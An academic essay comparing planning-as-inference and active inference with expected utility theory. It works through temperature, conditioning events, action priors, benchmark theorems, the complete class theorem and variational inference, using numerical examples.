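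The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two likelihoods. The mathematics for the logistic agent has no exact solution, so Piray used several approximations and set the size of its exploration bonus to one half. The logistic agent stayed far ahead of the exponential one with values from 0.25 to 1. But Piray's equations for the exponential agent use a temperature of 1, and a higher temperature would have given that agent a smaller bonus. Some of the gap may therefore be due to the temperature, although no temperature would have let the exponential agent tell noise from drift.

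Piray also needed a standard from outside the inference to compare the agents. Each agent pursues its own definition of success, and nothing in probability theory makes one definition better than another. He ranked the agents by how much payoff they lost, that is, by expected reward.

### Drawing the line for success

A designer can also condition on an event that either happens or doesn't, instead of using a graded likelihood. As with Attias's planner, this amounts to giving some outcomes a utility of 1 and the rest 0. Even when everyone agrees that more reward is better, they still have to decide how much reward counts as the event happening.

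| Conditioning event | Probability if safe | Probability if risky | Posterior (safe / risky) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward is 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0% / 100% |
| Reward is at least −1 | 1 | 0.3 | 77% / 23% |
| Reward is at least −2 | 1 | 1 | 50% / 50% |
| Reward is −2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0% / 100% |

An agent that conditions on a reward of 0 is certain to take the risky action, because the safe one can't produce that result. If a reward of −1 also counts as success, the agent usually takes the safe action. If every possible reward counts, conditioning has no effect and the agent follows its action prior. The agent in the last row aims for the worst outcome. Its calculation is just as valid, and in this example it behaves the same as the agent in the first row.

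Hemmatian and colleagues find the same problem in a choice of restaurant. One restaurant is familiar and decent, while a new one is equally likely to be great or terrible. A theorist could define the state the diner expects to reach as "having eaten good food", and the diner would then choose whichever restaurant makes that state more likely. They point out that the theory then depends on what counts as "good". If only a great meal counts, the diner goes to the new restaurant. If a decent meal is enough, the diner goes to the familiar one, which is certain to provide it, while the new one has only a half chance of doing so.

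An event can also leave out considerations that the designer cares about. Hemmatian and his co-authors discuss cancer tests, where doctors accept many false alarms in order to miss very few cancers, even though any given sample is unlikely to be cancerous. They use this example against the idea that people pursue the most expected outcome. An inference agent could handle it by conditioning on the event that no cancer goes undetected, but then the best test is one that flags every sample. To rule that out, the designer has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each cancer found. Hemmatian and his co-authors note that researchers usually make the opposite choice in their own experiments, holding false positives to 5% and allowing false negatives to reach 20%. Doctors and researchers could agree about how a test performs and still disagree about which errors matter more.

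### The temperature at which the choice flips

When each action's result is certain and the action prior is uniform, the temperature affects only how often the agent takes the better action. This makes the temperature seem like a less important choice, a setting for noise or exploration that is separate from the agent's preferences.

That stops being true when results depend on chance and the agent uses exact conditioning, which also revises its beliefs about how chance events will turn out. Let *x* = exp(−1/α) be the success probability of a reward of −1 at temperature α. The safe action then has success probability *x*, and the risky action has 0.3 + 0.7*x*². These are equal when *x* is 3/7, which corresponds to a temperature of 1/ln(7/3), or about 1.18. The agent favours the risky action below that temperature and the safe one above it. At a temperature of 0.5 it takes the risky action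 70% of the time, and at 2 it takes the safe action 52% of the time.

As the temperature approaches zero, the success probability stays at 1 for a reward of 0 but approaches zero for a reward of −1 or −2. Success then simply means that the reward is 0, and the agent is almost certain to gamble. At a very high temperature, the exponential is nearly straight between −2 and 0, so it ranks the actions by expected reward, as the linear likelihood does. But all the success probabilities are then close to 1, so the agent takes each action almost equally often. At a temperature of 100, it takes the safe action 50.1% of the time.

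Levine notes that a separate temperature α doesn't make the method more general, because one can always multiply the reward by 1/α instead. Doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving the temperature. In the example, doubling the rewards at a temperature of 2 changes the favoured action from safe to risky. Doubling a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can't change the favoured action, because its unit is arbitrary. Exact conditioning therefore ranks gambles by the expected exponential of the scaled reward, and the reward determines that ranking only once the designer has chosen a temperature.

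### Changes that leave the posterior alone

With the exponential likelihood, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the inference. Subtracting 5, for example, multiplies each action's score by exp(−5), and this factor cancels when the agent rescales its probabilities. Levine can therefore subtract the largest possible reward from every reward. Multiplying every reward and the temperature by the same positive number also makes no difference.

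Adding the same number to every step's reward preserves the trajectories' relative weights only if they all have the same length. If the process stops after three steps under one plan and after five under another, subtracting 1 from each step's reward lowers the longer plan's total by 2 more than the shorter plan's. At a temperature of 1, this divides the longer plan's weight relative to the shorter one by *e*², or about 7. The designer has in effect introduced a preference for finishing early.

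With other likelihoods, even a one-step choice can depend on where zero is on the reward scale. If the designer subtracts 3 from every reward and keeps the logistic function, the safe action scores 0.0180 and the risky one 0.0189, so the risky action is now preferred. This happens because the lower part of the logistic curve is almost exponential. The designer therefore has to decide which reward counts as neutral when using the logistic likelihood, a decision that has no effect with the exponential.

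With any likelihood, the designer can multiply every outcome's success probability by the same positive number without changing the posterior, as long as none of the probabilities exceeds 1. Adding a constant to them can change it. If the linear likelihood becomes (reward + 4)/4, which is half the old value plus a half, the safe action scores 0.75 and the risky one 0.65. The safe action still ranks first, because halving every value and adding a constant preserves the ranking by expected utility, but the probability of taking it drops from 62.5% to 54%. This changes the behavior of an agent that chooses at random from the posterior, but not of one that always takes the most probable action.

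### Habits as hidden rewards

Adding a constant to only one action's rewards changes the posterior in the same way as changing the action prior. Suppose the agent's prior is 55% for the safe action and 45% for the risky one. With the exponential likelihood at a temperature of 1, it takes the safe action 53% of the time instead of 48%, so the safe action becomes the more likely of the two. An agent with an even prior would behave the same way if the safe action yielded −0.8 instead of −1.

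Levine's conversion of priors into rewards works at any temperature if the designer first multiplies the logarithm of the prior by the temperature, α, so the same prior is equivalent to a larger reward at a higher temperature. A 55/45 prior over two actions is equivalent to a reward difference of 0.2 points at a temperature of 1 and 2 points at a temperature of 10. The action prior is therefore a fourth way for value to enter, alongside the likelihood, the event and the temperature.

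An even prior doesn't entirely avoid this, because it depends on how the designer lists the actions. Suppose the agent can play safe by pressing a button with either hand, and the designer counts these as two actions. An even prior over the three actions then gives playing safe a probability of two-thirds. After conditioning, the agent plays safe 65% of the time, although neither the rewards nor the odds have changed.

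Some designers deliberately put the agent's whole purpose in the action prior. In *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022), each agent has two possible actions. To give the agents "a sense of goal-directedness or purpose", the paper assigns each action a prior probability that increases exponentially as its expected free energy falls. Expected free energy depends on beliefs about outcomes, which are biased towards the states the agent is supposed to encounter. This is formally a prior over actions, but specifying it requires evaluating their consequences first.

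Some habits don't express a preference about outcomes. If an electrician moves a light switch and someone still reaches for the old spot, that doesn't show she values touching a bare wall. A prior that records only what she has done before assigns probabilities to her movements, whatever they lead to. It can still be described as a utility function over trajectories, since a trajectory includes the actions, but we learn little from this about what she wants. The argument that inference brings back a utility is therefore weaker for the action prior than for the likelihood or the event, because the prior doesn't have to contain an evaluation of outcomes, although it does in the spin glass paper.

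### Observable events and learned preferences

Defenders of the inference view can reply that the conditioning event is often an ordinary fact. In the first block-stacking experiment by Kappen and his colleagues, the event is that four blocks form a tower at a specified position, which a camera could check. Nobody has to say how good the tower is, or whether half a tower for certain is better than an even chance of a whole one.

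They can also point out that the same calculation often has nothing to do with preferences. Suppose a detective knows that a suspect left home at half past eight and was at the station by nine. She infers that he took the bus, because walking would have taken too long. She uses the probability of his arriving by nine if he took the bus in the same way that a planner uses the probability of reaching the goal. It would be strange to conclude that she has a utility function over arrival times.

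The detective's case is a good reason not to look for a utility in Bayes' rule itself. But she conditions on the arrival because it happened, whereas a planner conditions on an event that hasn't happened, and no evidence favors that event over another. "The reward is −2" is as observable as "the reward is 0". The planner also acts on the result of its inference, while the detective only believes hers. If we know which event a planner conditions on, we can predict which outcomes it will try to bring about, which is the main thing we learn from an agent's utility function.

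The reply is more convincing as a point about how little the designer has to specify to define an event. Sorting outcomes into two groups is much easier than grading them all, and a planner with a target state can fairly be said to have no explicit utility function. But if the target becomes unreachable, its probability is zero under every plan and Bayes' rule no longer gives an answer, whereas a graded likelihood would still favour plans that come close.

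A different reply is that the agent can learn its preferences, so nobody has to specify them. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* describes the usual view among philosophers, that there are two kinds of learning. In epistemic learning, an agent adjusts its beliefs to match the world. In value learning, it learns to tell good from bad and tends to repeat actions that had preferred outcomes. Someone who wants to do without utility would like epistemic learning to be enough. The agent would learn which outcomes are normal for it and treat those as success.

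Such learning can go wrong, as it did for the animal that learned to expect its fever. Suppose an agent has always taken the risky action and has seen a reward of 0 on 30% of occasions, −2 on 70%, and never −1. If it uses these frequencies as its probabilities of success, the risky action scores 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.58, and the safe action scores zero, so the agent will keep taking the risky action. It also favours −2 over 0 because −2 has happened more often, much as someone in Gershman's example would come to favour poverty. An agent that had always taken the safe action would learn to rank that action higher and would keep taking it. No designer specified either ranking, but each controls the agent's choices just as a specified one would.

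Value learning would avoid this result, because the agent would also register how good or bad each outcome was. But the signal it would use to do this, such as pain or the taste of food, already ranks the outcomes.

Where a ranking comes from doesn't seem to settle whether it is a belief or a utility, because both sides could be right about its evolutionary origin and still disagree about utility. In the free energy models that Gershman discusses, evolution gave us the belief that harmful states are improbable. Hemmatian and his co-authors think that utility could come from pleasure and pain, which evolution also shaped.

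Yon and colleagues offer a better test, based on the philosophical idea of direction of fit. A belief-like state works well when the agent adjusts it to fit the world, and a desire-like state works well when the world comes to match it. Suppose the agent discovers that the risky action yields 0 with a probability of only 0.1. It should revise its model, and at a temperature of 1 the risky action's score then drops from 0.395 to 0.222, below the safe action's 0.368. It has no reason to revise its optimality likelihood, because the discovery concerns how often a reward of 0 occurs, not whether that reward counts as going well. If the agent lowered its standard for going well after every bad outcome, it would soon stop trying to avoid bad outcomes. By this test, the model is a belief and the likelihood is a desire, whether a designer wrote the likelihood, evolution supplied it or the agent learned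 it.

The origin of a ranking does matter for other questions. If an agent learns its preferences, its designer hasn't written in an explicit utility function, although the agent may end up storing one. Knowing the origin also helps predict what the agent will do later. An agent with a fixed ranking will pursue the same outcomes in a new environment, while one that keeps learning its preferences from what usually happens to it may come to want whatever the new environment provides.

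## The case that probability and utility describe the same preferences

If active inference and expected utility theory are notational variants, as Gershman suspects, then asking whether a ranking is really a belief or a utility may be like asking whether a distance is really in miles or kilometers. Economists and mathematicians have proved results that seem to support this view, showing how to turn a utility function into a probability, or move part of a probability into a utility, without changing any choice. But the results rest on different assumptions, and people sometimes cite one of them, the complete class theorem, for a conclusion it doesn't prove.

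### Beating a benchmark

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, reinterpret expected utility as the probability of doing at least as well as a benchmark. They assume that an agent satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and that its utility function, U, is bounded and increases as prizes get better. Because the zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, they can give the worst prize a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The rescaled function then has the form of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity comes out no higher than a given value. So there is a random prize V, the benchmark, for which

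Pr(V ≤ x) = U(x)

and V can be independent of all the gambles under comparison. For a gamble X, the expected utility is

Σ Pr(X = x) × U(x) = Σ Pr(X = x) × Pr(V ≤ x) = Pr(X ≥ V)

where the sum runs over the prizes x. The last step needs independence, because it multiplies the probability of winning x by the overall probability that x is good enough.

The woman choosing between £40 and a coin toss for £100 or nothing has utilities of 0 for nothing, 0.6 for £40 and 1 for £100. Her benchmark is therefore £40 with probability 0.6 and £100 with probability 0.4. An option succeeds if its outcome meets the benchmark. The sure £40 succeeds with probability 0.6, because it meets the benchmark only when the benchmark is £40. The toss succeeds with probability 0.5, because winning £100 always meets the benchmark and winning nothing never does. These probabilities equal the expected utilities of the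 two options.

The exponentiated utilities that made her prefer the toss rescale to 0, 0.48 and 1. They give a different benchmark, which £40 meets only 48% of the time.

Levine's optimality likelihood also has a benchmark. Under the exponential likelihood, an action succeeds if its reward reaches a random threshold, which lies below zero by an exponentially distributed amount whose mean is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the threshold is above −1 about 63% of the time, so the safe action, which has a reward of −1, succeeds only 37% of the time. The most likely thresholds are those closest to the best possible reward, so the agent has a reason to gamble. In the opposite case, a risk-averse person's benchmark is most likely to be low. Castagnoli and Li Calzi describe such a person as someone who believes in Murphy's law.

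They suggest that the benchmark could represent what the agent would get by walking away from the decision, a minimum acceptable outcome that the agent isn't sure of, or what someone in the agent's position could fairly expect. They admit that none of these interpretations completely convinces them. The theorem doesn't depend on any of these interpretations, since it guarantees only that some random variable has the right distribution.

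### Targets that move with the world

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities in a gamble as given, whereas Leonard Savage derives both the probabilities and the utilities from an agent's preferences among actions whose results depend on the state of the world. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, prove that the benchmark interpretation also applies to Savage's theory. If an agent satisfies his axioms, nobody can tell from its choices whether it is maximizing expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target. Bordley and LiCalzi regard the choice between the two descriptions as "a question of convenience".

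They also point out that analysts already measure utilities as probabilities. The woman's utility of 0.6 for £40 means she would be equally happy with £40 or a 60% chance of £100. The utility language lacks an event that has this probability, and the target provides one.

The equivalence holds only if the target is independent of the gambles. Bordley and LiCalzi give the example of an investor whose target return depends on inflation. Suppose high and low inflation are equally likely and two funds pay as follows.

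| Inflation | Fund A | Fund B | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (4%) | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| Low (0%) | 2% | 6% | 1% |

Fund A and Fund B each pay 6% or 2% with equal probability, so any utility function over these returns gives them the same expected utility. But Fund A always meets the target, while Fund B meets it half the time. An investor who wants to meet the target will prefer Fund A, and no utility function over these returns can represent that preference.

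Bordley and LiCalzi suggest adjusting the returns for inflation. In real terms, Fund A pays about 2% either way, Fund B pays about −2% or 6%, and the target is always about 1%. The target is then independent of the funds, and a utility function over real returns gives the right answer. Some targets that adapt to the prize also cause no difficulty. If an investor raises her target halfway towards what she actually earns, she meets the new target exactly when she would have met the original one.

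If no adjustment is available, the utility has to depend on the state as well as the prize. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) prove in *Benchmarking real-valued acts* that an agent acts as if it has a benchmark exactly when its preferences have a state-dependent utility representation. The result assumes a finite number of states, at least three of which matter to the agent, and some technical conditions. Ordinary expected utility is the case where the benchmark is independent of the actions.

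This gives defenders of inference a small advantage, because targets can represent preferences that a utility function over prizes can't. But a critic can include the inflation rate in the description of the outcome, and then a utility function fits the investor's choices again. The advantage is larger if the target depends on the whole gamble, as it might for someone who becomes more demanding when she hears a generous offer, whatever she ends up winning. Castagnoli and Li Calzi show that such a person can violate expected utility theory even though she still maximizes a probability.

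### What the complete class theorem proves

Supporters of active inference sometimes cite the complete class theorem as proof that priors and utility functions are interchangeable. The theorem is a result in statistics about rules for choosing an action after seeing data. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) defines a decision problem by its possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of the data in each state, and a loss function that measures how bad each action is in each state. A rule's risk in a state is its expected loss in that state. One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher than the other's and is lower in at least one state. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it, and Bayes if it minimizes average risk under some prior over the states.

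If the number of states and the losses are finite, every admissible rule is Bayes. Conversely, every rule that is Bayes for a prior giving each state positive probability is admissible.

*Complete Class* (2018) illustrates the theorem with two states and payoffs in place of losses. One action pays 2 in either state, a second pays 1 in the first state and 10 in the second, and a third pays 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither of the other actions alone dominates the first, but tossing a coin to choose between them does, because it has an expected payoff of 5.5 in either state. The first action also isn't best under any prior, since at least one of the other two always has an expected payoff of 5.5 or more. In general, the payoffs available from mixtures form a convex set, and an admissible rule lies on its edge. A straight line (a hyperplane in higher dimensions) can touch the set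 at that point, and its slope determines the prior.

The prior may have to assign some states zero probability, as a reader of the essay pointed out. Suppose a coin always lands the same way, and a forecaster's loss is the squared error of her stated probability of heads. Always forecasting zero is admissible, because any other forecast does worse if the coin always lands tails. But it minimizes expected loss only for someone certain of tails.

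With infinitely many states, an admissible rule need not be Bayes. For example, the sample average is an admissible estimator of the mean of a normal distribution, but it is not a Bayes rule. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) gives conditions under which every admissible rule is either Bayes or a limit of Bayes rules.

None of this derives a utility function from a prior, because the decision problem includes a loss function from the start. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) makes this objection when it compares the theorem with other arguments for expected utility. *Complete Class* sketches a way to derive the losses by applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to the agent's preferences within each state, but the utilities then come from their theorem. The prior is also the wrong kind for active inference, because it represents how likely each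 state of the world is rather than how much the agent wants each outcome.

Priors and losses can also be exchanged, but in a more limited way. A Bayes rule depends on the prior probability of each state only through its product with the loss in that state. The prior can therefore be multiplied by any positive weight on the states if the loss is divided by the same weight, and *Why the Decision Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference* (2012) calls the two "perfect substitutes" in this sense. In the example, the second and third actions both average 5.5 if the states are equally likely. If every payoff in the second state doubles and that state becomes half as likely relative to the first, the two actions are still tied, at 7.33. An observer who sees only choices can't tell these two descriptions apart.

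However, the weight applies equally to every action in a state, so moving it into the prior can't remove the loss function, which is still needed to rank the actions in each state.

### Betting on rain

The same exchange makes it hard to infer someone's beliefs from his bets. Suppose a man always regards £1 if it rains tomorrow as worth the same as £2 if it stays dry, for prizes up to £30. He may think rain is twice as likely as dry weather, or he may think the two are equally likely but have twice as much use for money in the rain, when he'll need a taxi. Either way, a pound in the rain counts for twice as much as a pound in the dry, and that ratio determines all his bets.

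Savage's theorem gives the man with the taxi a unique probability of rain, two-thirds, but only because it assumes that a prize has the same utility in every state. That assumption rules out the taxi explanation without showing that it is false. Castagnoli and LiCalzi allow state-dependent preferences and still obtain a unique probability, because their benchmark never exceeds the top prize, so the top prize meets it in every state. For this man, the probability is again two-thirds. To restore even odds, a theorist would have to allow a benchmark that even £30 would fail to meet half the time in dry weather.

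The same ambiguity arises for an agent that infers its actions. If it conditions on success, its choices depend on the probability of each state multiplied by the probability of success in that state. So an observer can't always tell whether the agent avoids an action because it expects bad weather or because it strongly dislikes it.

One can ask the man for a forecast, or see whether he takes an umbrella when no money is involved. Asking him to compare the value of a pound in different weather is harder, as Bordley and LiCalzi point out about state-dependent utilities in general. These methods use evidence beyond his bets, and they may well work. The result is a limit on what bets can reveal, but it doesn't show that he has no separate beliefs and desires.

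### Two sets of beliefs for one traveller

Savage assigns probabilities to states and utilities to consequences. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the representation theorem, assigns both to the same things, as *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* explains. A proposition such as "I take the left path" has a probability and also a desirability. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, gives the basic rule for two propositions that can't both be true:

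Des(A or B) = Des(A) × P(A | A or B) + Des(B) × P(B | A or B)

The desirability of a proposition is thus the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities.

This theory allows more freedom than Savage's. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, give a formula for moving part of an agent's desires into its beliefs. The formula multiplies each outcome's probability by g(u) = 1 + βu, where u is the outcome's utility and β is a constant that keeps g(u) positive for every outcome. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to one and divides each utility by g(u). An option with expected utility E now has expected utility E/(1 + βE), apart from a constant factor. This increases with E, so the ranking of options stays the same.

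*Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* (Demski, 2018) gives an example in which a traveller chooses between two paths without knowing which of two worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp and the right path to a pleasant village. She considers the worlds equally likely and hasn't decided which path to take. With β equal to 0.5, her beliefs and values change as follows.

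| Path and world | Old probability | Old value | New probability | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 25% | 1 | 37.5% | 0.67 |
| Right path, Left World | 25% | −1 | 12.5% | −2 |
| Left path, Right World | 25% | −0.5 | 18.75% | −0.67 |
| Right path, Right World | 25% | 0.5 | 31.25% | 0.4 |

With the old numbers, the left path is worth 0.25 on average and the right path −0.25. With the new ones, they are worth 0.22 and −0.29, so she goes left in both cases. But she used to think she had a 50% chance of being in Left World whichever path she took. Now she thinks the chance is 67% if she goes left and 29% if she goes right, as if choosing a path were evidence about where she is.

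One reader objected that the person choosing can't really hold these beliefs. If she thinks the world doesn't depend on her choice, each world must be as likely on one path as on the other, and the new numbers violate that condition. Demski accepts that the correlation between choice and world is strange but thinks it follows from Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms. He grants that Savage's axioms make the change impossible, but thinks they rule it out by assumption.

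Both seem to be right, but about different questions. The traveller's preferences alone don't determine her probabilities. But suppose she makes the trip a hundred times, a coin flip determines which world she is in each time, and she always goes left. She will find the golden city about half the time, which matches the old probabilities but not the new ones. Someone who thinks of probability as only one part of a preference ranking can say the new numbers were never meant as forecasts. That is consistent, but it gives up the usual reason for wanting a probabilistic model, which is to predict what will happen.

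### From probabilities to utilities

Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, go in the other direction and derive a utility function from probabilities. They start with any system that behaves randomly and assume that it does some things more often because they are more desirable. They require utilities to be real numbers and to increase with probability. Utilities must also add up, apart from a constant. The utility of coffee and a croissant, for example, is the utility of the coffee plus that of the croissant given the coffee. The probabilities of the same events multiply, and the only increasing function that turns these products into sums is a logarithm. So they conclude that

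U(event) = a × log P(event) + b

where a is a positive number that they call the temperature. Minus the logarithm of a probability is also the standard measure of information, so on this account a less desirable event carries more information when it happens.

For a soft policy with a uniform action prior, the formula recovers the differences in reward if the observer knows the temperature. If the prior is not uniform, the formula also counts the agent's habits as utility.

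The assumption that more probable means more desirable seems reasonable for things a system does on purpose, but much less so for things that happen to it. Ortega and Braun distinguish the probabilities with which a system produces its outputs from those with which it expects its inputs, but their definition of utility covers both. Applying that definition to inputs repeats the mistake of learning preferences from frequencies, which made an agent favour −2 over 0 because −2 had happened more often.

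Rosas and colleagues use the logarithm without this assumption. They start with utilities and define a distribution q that gives each outcome a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. The woman's three prizes then have probabilities of 18%, 33% and 49%. The average of −log q is 1.11 for the sure money and 1.21 for the toss. Minimizing this average is the same as maximizing expected utility, so she takes the £40, as before. Exponentiating her utilities changed her choice earlier because the exponentials themselves were averaged, whereas here the logarithm undoes the exponential before the averaging.

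Rosas and colleagues see this as the basis for active inference's use of priors in place of rewards. It shows that a preference distribution can contain all the information in a utility function, but q isn't a forecast. The woman doesn't expect to win £100 49% of the time, and she can't win it if she takes the £40.

### Choosing a vocabulary

A defender of inference can cite the benchmark theorem to show that a theory of rational choice needs no separate term for utility. A critic can reply that the benchmark's distribution function has the same values as the utility function it replaces. Both are right, because any translation that preserves the agent's ranking of gambles also preserves the implied utility function. So the equivalence is no evidence that inference removes the need for preferences, although it does undermine the idea that preferences require a special kind of quantity.

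Even if the two vocabularies are equivalent, one may still be more useful than the other. Experiments often find that people are cautious about gains and take risks to avoid losses. Bordley and LiCalzi show that this pattern follows if someone's target is uncertain but probably close to what she already has. This could be a good explanation if researchers have an independent way to find out her target. Bordley and LiCalzi suggest asking people to draw its probability distribution. If researchers instead work out the target from her choices, they have only described those choices again.

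Targets have some practical advantages for specifying goals. Bordley and LiCalzi imagine one executive who puts the lowest acceptable profit between 8% and 12% and another who puts it between 10% and 14%. The two can ask each other for reasons and evidence, which is harder to do with two utility curves. Targets also distinguish executives who disagree about what a shared goal requires from executives who have different goals, which is easy to miss when each only reports a utility function. Bordley and LiCalzi also suggest building a complicated goal out of simpler ones. For example, a house might be worth buying if its price is reasonable, or if it has both a good location and adequate facilities.

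However, a target can make a value judgement look like a factual question. A customer's requirements are facts that a contractor can learn by asking. But Bordley and LiCalzi construct a target from Savage's axioms using a random number unrelated to anything in the agent's world, so no observation could tell the agent what the target is. If the agent's preferences change, it hasn't discovered a fact about the target.

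Learning what to want may therefore need its own theory. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, note that standard decision theory allows for uncertainty about facts but treats values as fixed. They extend Jeffrey and Bolker's framework so that an agent can refine its values as well as its beliefs. They also prove a counterpart, for refining values, to the theorem that information is worth having. The extended framework covers both kinds of learning but still gives the agent desirabilities as well as probabilities. It seems a better fit for someone unsure whether she wants to be an architect, since she may need to learn more about the work and reconsider what she cares about.

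## What each form of inference maximizes

An agent's choices between gambles reveal a ranking, however a theorist describes them. So if critics are right that inference brings a utility function back, they should be able to say which one, and that depends on the kind of inference. Given the same rewards, beliefs and temperature, some procedures favour a safe action that always yields −1, while others favour a risky one that yields 0 with probability 0.3 and −2 otherwise.

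### Exact conditioning

Exact conditioning relies on β(s, a), the probability that this step and all later ones go well. With the exponential likelihood, this is

β(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/α) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) β(s′)

where s′ is the next state and β(s′) averages β(s′, a′) over the action prior. Taking logarithms and multiplying by the temperature puts these probabilities on the same scale as reward. If Q(s, a) = α log β(s, a) and V(s) = α log β(s), then

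Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + α log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)/α)

A rule of this kind is called a backup because it carries value back from later states to earlier ones. The ordinary backup in reinforcement learning adds the reward to the average of V(s′). This one exponentiates the values, averages them and then takes the logarithm. The two backups agree if the next state is certain, because the logarithm and the exponential cancel. When chance decides between next states that differ in value, the exponential gives the better ones extra weight, so this backup produces a higher result than the ordinary one.

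In the example, the risky action's two results can represent next states worth 0 and −2, with an expected value of −1.4. The backup above gives the risky action a value of −0.12 at a temperature of 0.1, −0.93 at 1 and −1.396 at 100, while the safe action scores −1 at every temperature.

Levine calls this backup optimistic, because one very good outcome can dominate it even if terrible outcomes are much more likely. At a temperature of 1, an action with a 1% chance of a reward of 0 scores at least −4.6, however bad the other 99% of cases are, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed reward of −5.

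The agent is optimistic because it conditions its beliefs about chance on success. Once it assumes that things went well, its probability that the risky action gives a reward of 0 rises from 30% to 76%. Rawat describes the same effect as a bias in the inferred transitions towards favourable outcomes. Levine explains that the agent in effect assumes it can control the dynamics, with a penalty that grows as it departs from the true probabilities. The example fits this explanation. If the risky action really had a 76% chance of giving 0, its average reward would be −0.48. Subtracting the KL divergence of the altered probabilities from the true ones, which is 0.45, gives the score of −0.93. Levine warns that nobody has this control in practice, and that the resulting policies can lead to disastrous outcomes.

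Taking a logarithm doesn't change the order of the actions, so an agent that always takes the top-scoring action maximizes expected utility, with exp(reward/temperature) as its utility function. An agent that samples its action from the posterior instead moves only part of the way toward that maximum. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) considers an agent that follows some policy and then adopts the actions it took when it succeeded. He proves that this never lowers the success rate, and that it gives the largest first-order improvement available within a certain distance of the old policy. That distance is small if the actions have similar success rates. For example, if an agent starts by choosing evenly between two slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, its success rate improves from 50% to only 50.005%.

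With the safe and risky actions, conditioning at a temperature of 1 similarly raises the agent's probability of success from 38.13% to 38.18% but lowers the expected reward from −1.2 to −1.207. This can happen when a procedure maximizes the exponential of reward, but it shouldn't happen when a procedure maximizes reward itself.

Russo also points out that conditioning on success selects for lucky draws as well as good actions, and an agent that imitates the successful trajectories can copy only the actions. In the example, the conditioned trajectories have an average reward of −0.73, but an agent that follows the inferred policy gets −1.21.

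### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's remedy is to let inference change the probabilities of actions but not those of chance events. Variational inference approximates a distribution by finding the closest member of a simpler family, usually as measured by KL divergence. Levine's family contains only the distributions that some policy π could produce under the true dynamics:

q(τ) = p(s₁) × ∏ π(aₜ | sₜ) p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

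The same dynamics appear in the posterior that q has to approximate, so they cancel when one computes the divergence. If the action prior is even, minimizing what remains is the same as maximizing

E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] + α × E[Σ H(π(· | sₜ))]

The first term is the expected reward. H is the entropy of the agent's choice, the average of the negative logarithm of each action's probability. It is zero if the agent is certain to take one action and 0.69 if it chooses between two with equal probability. The corresponding backup takes a plain average over the next states and uses the logarithm of a sum of exponentials only for the agent's own actions.

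With a single decision, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(expected reward/α), where α is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the weights are exp(−1) = 0.368 for the safe action and exp(−1.4) = 0.247 for the risky one, so the agent chooses the safe action with probability 0.60. That probability rises to 0.98 at a temperature of 0.1 and falls to 0.501 at 100. The safe action remains more likely at every temperature because the temperature no longer affects how the agent values uncertain outcomes.

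This is an unusual way to use variational inference. Statisticians normally restrict the family because the exact posterior is too hard to compute, and they regard the resulting error as a drawback. Here the exact posterior is easy to compute, and it favours the risky action. The log probability of success is −0.96, whereas the restricted family gives a lower bound of only −1.18. Someone who prefers the restricted answer is choosing a worse approximation because it leads to higher expected reward. Levine first derives the method by holding the dynamics fixed, calls this "perhaps a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from the graphical-model framework, and then shows that the method is also a form of variational inference.

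Fixed-dynamics inference also isn't exact conditioning on some other event. The probability of an event given an action is always an average over the action's possible outcomes, whereas fixed-dynamics inference exponentiates the average reward over those outcomes. It must compute each action's expected reward, as an ordinary maximizer of expected reward would, before it can turn the results into probabilities.

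The entropy bonus also affects what the agent does. It takes the risky action 40% of the time, which gives it an expected reward of −1.16 when it could have had −1. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) gives an example in which the bonus keeps an agent returning to the same choice. The agent can take a reward of 1 and stop, or take an action that gives no reward and may return it to the choice. At a temperature of 1, and with no chance of returning, the agent takes the reward 73% of the time. But each return gives it another opportunity to choose at random and collect the bonus. Solving Tolpin's equation for a 90% chance of returning shows that the agent takes the reward on only 22% of its visits. It still gets the reward about as often overall, 74% of the time, but it faces the choice 3.3 times on average instead of once. An agent that lingers like this is maximizing something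 besides reward, but whether that violates an axiom of expected utility is a separate question.

Tolpin avoids the bonus by inferring a policy instead of a trajectory. He gives each deterministic policy a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected return, and the agent draws one policy and sticks to it. In the example with safe and risky actions, this produces the same 60/40 split. In the example where the agent can return, it has a 73% chance of drawing the policy that takes the reward, whatever the chance of returning.

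Tolpin interprets the remaining randomness as uncertainty about preferences, so a small difference in return expresses a weak preference and a large difference a strong one. The size of the rewards then matters as well as their order. His method is faithful to expected reward, but it still relies on a utility function because the expected return defines the distribution from the start.

### Planning as a separate type of inference

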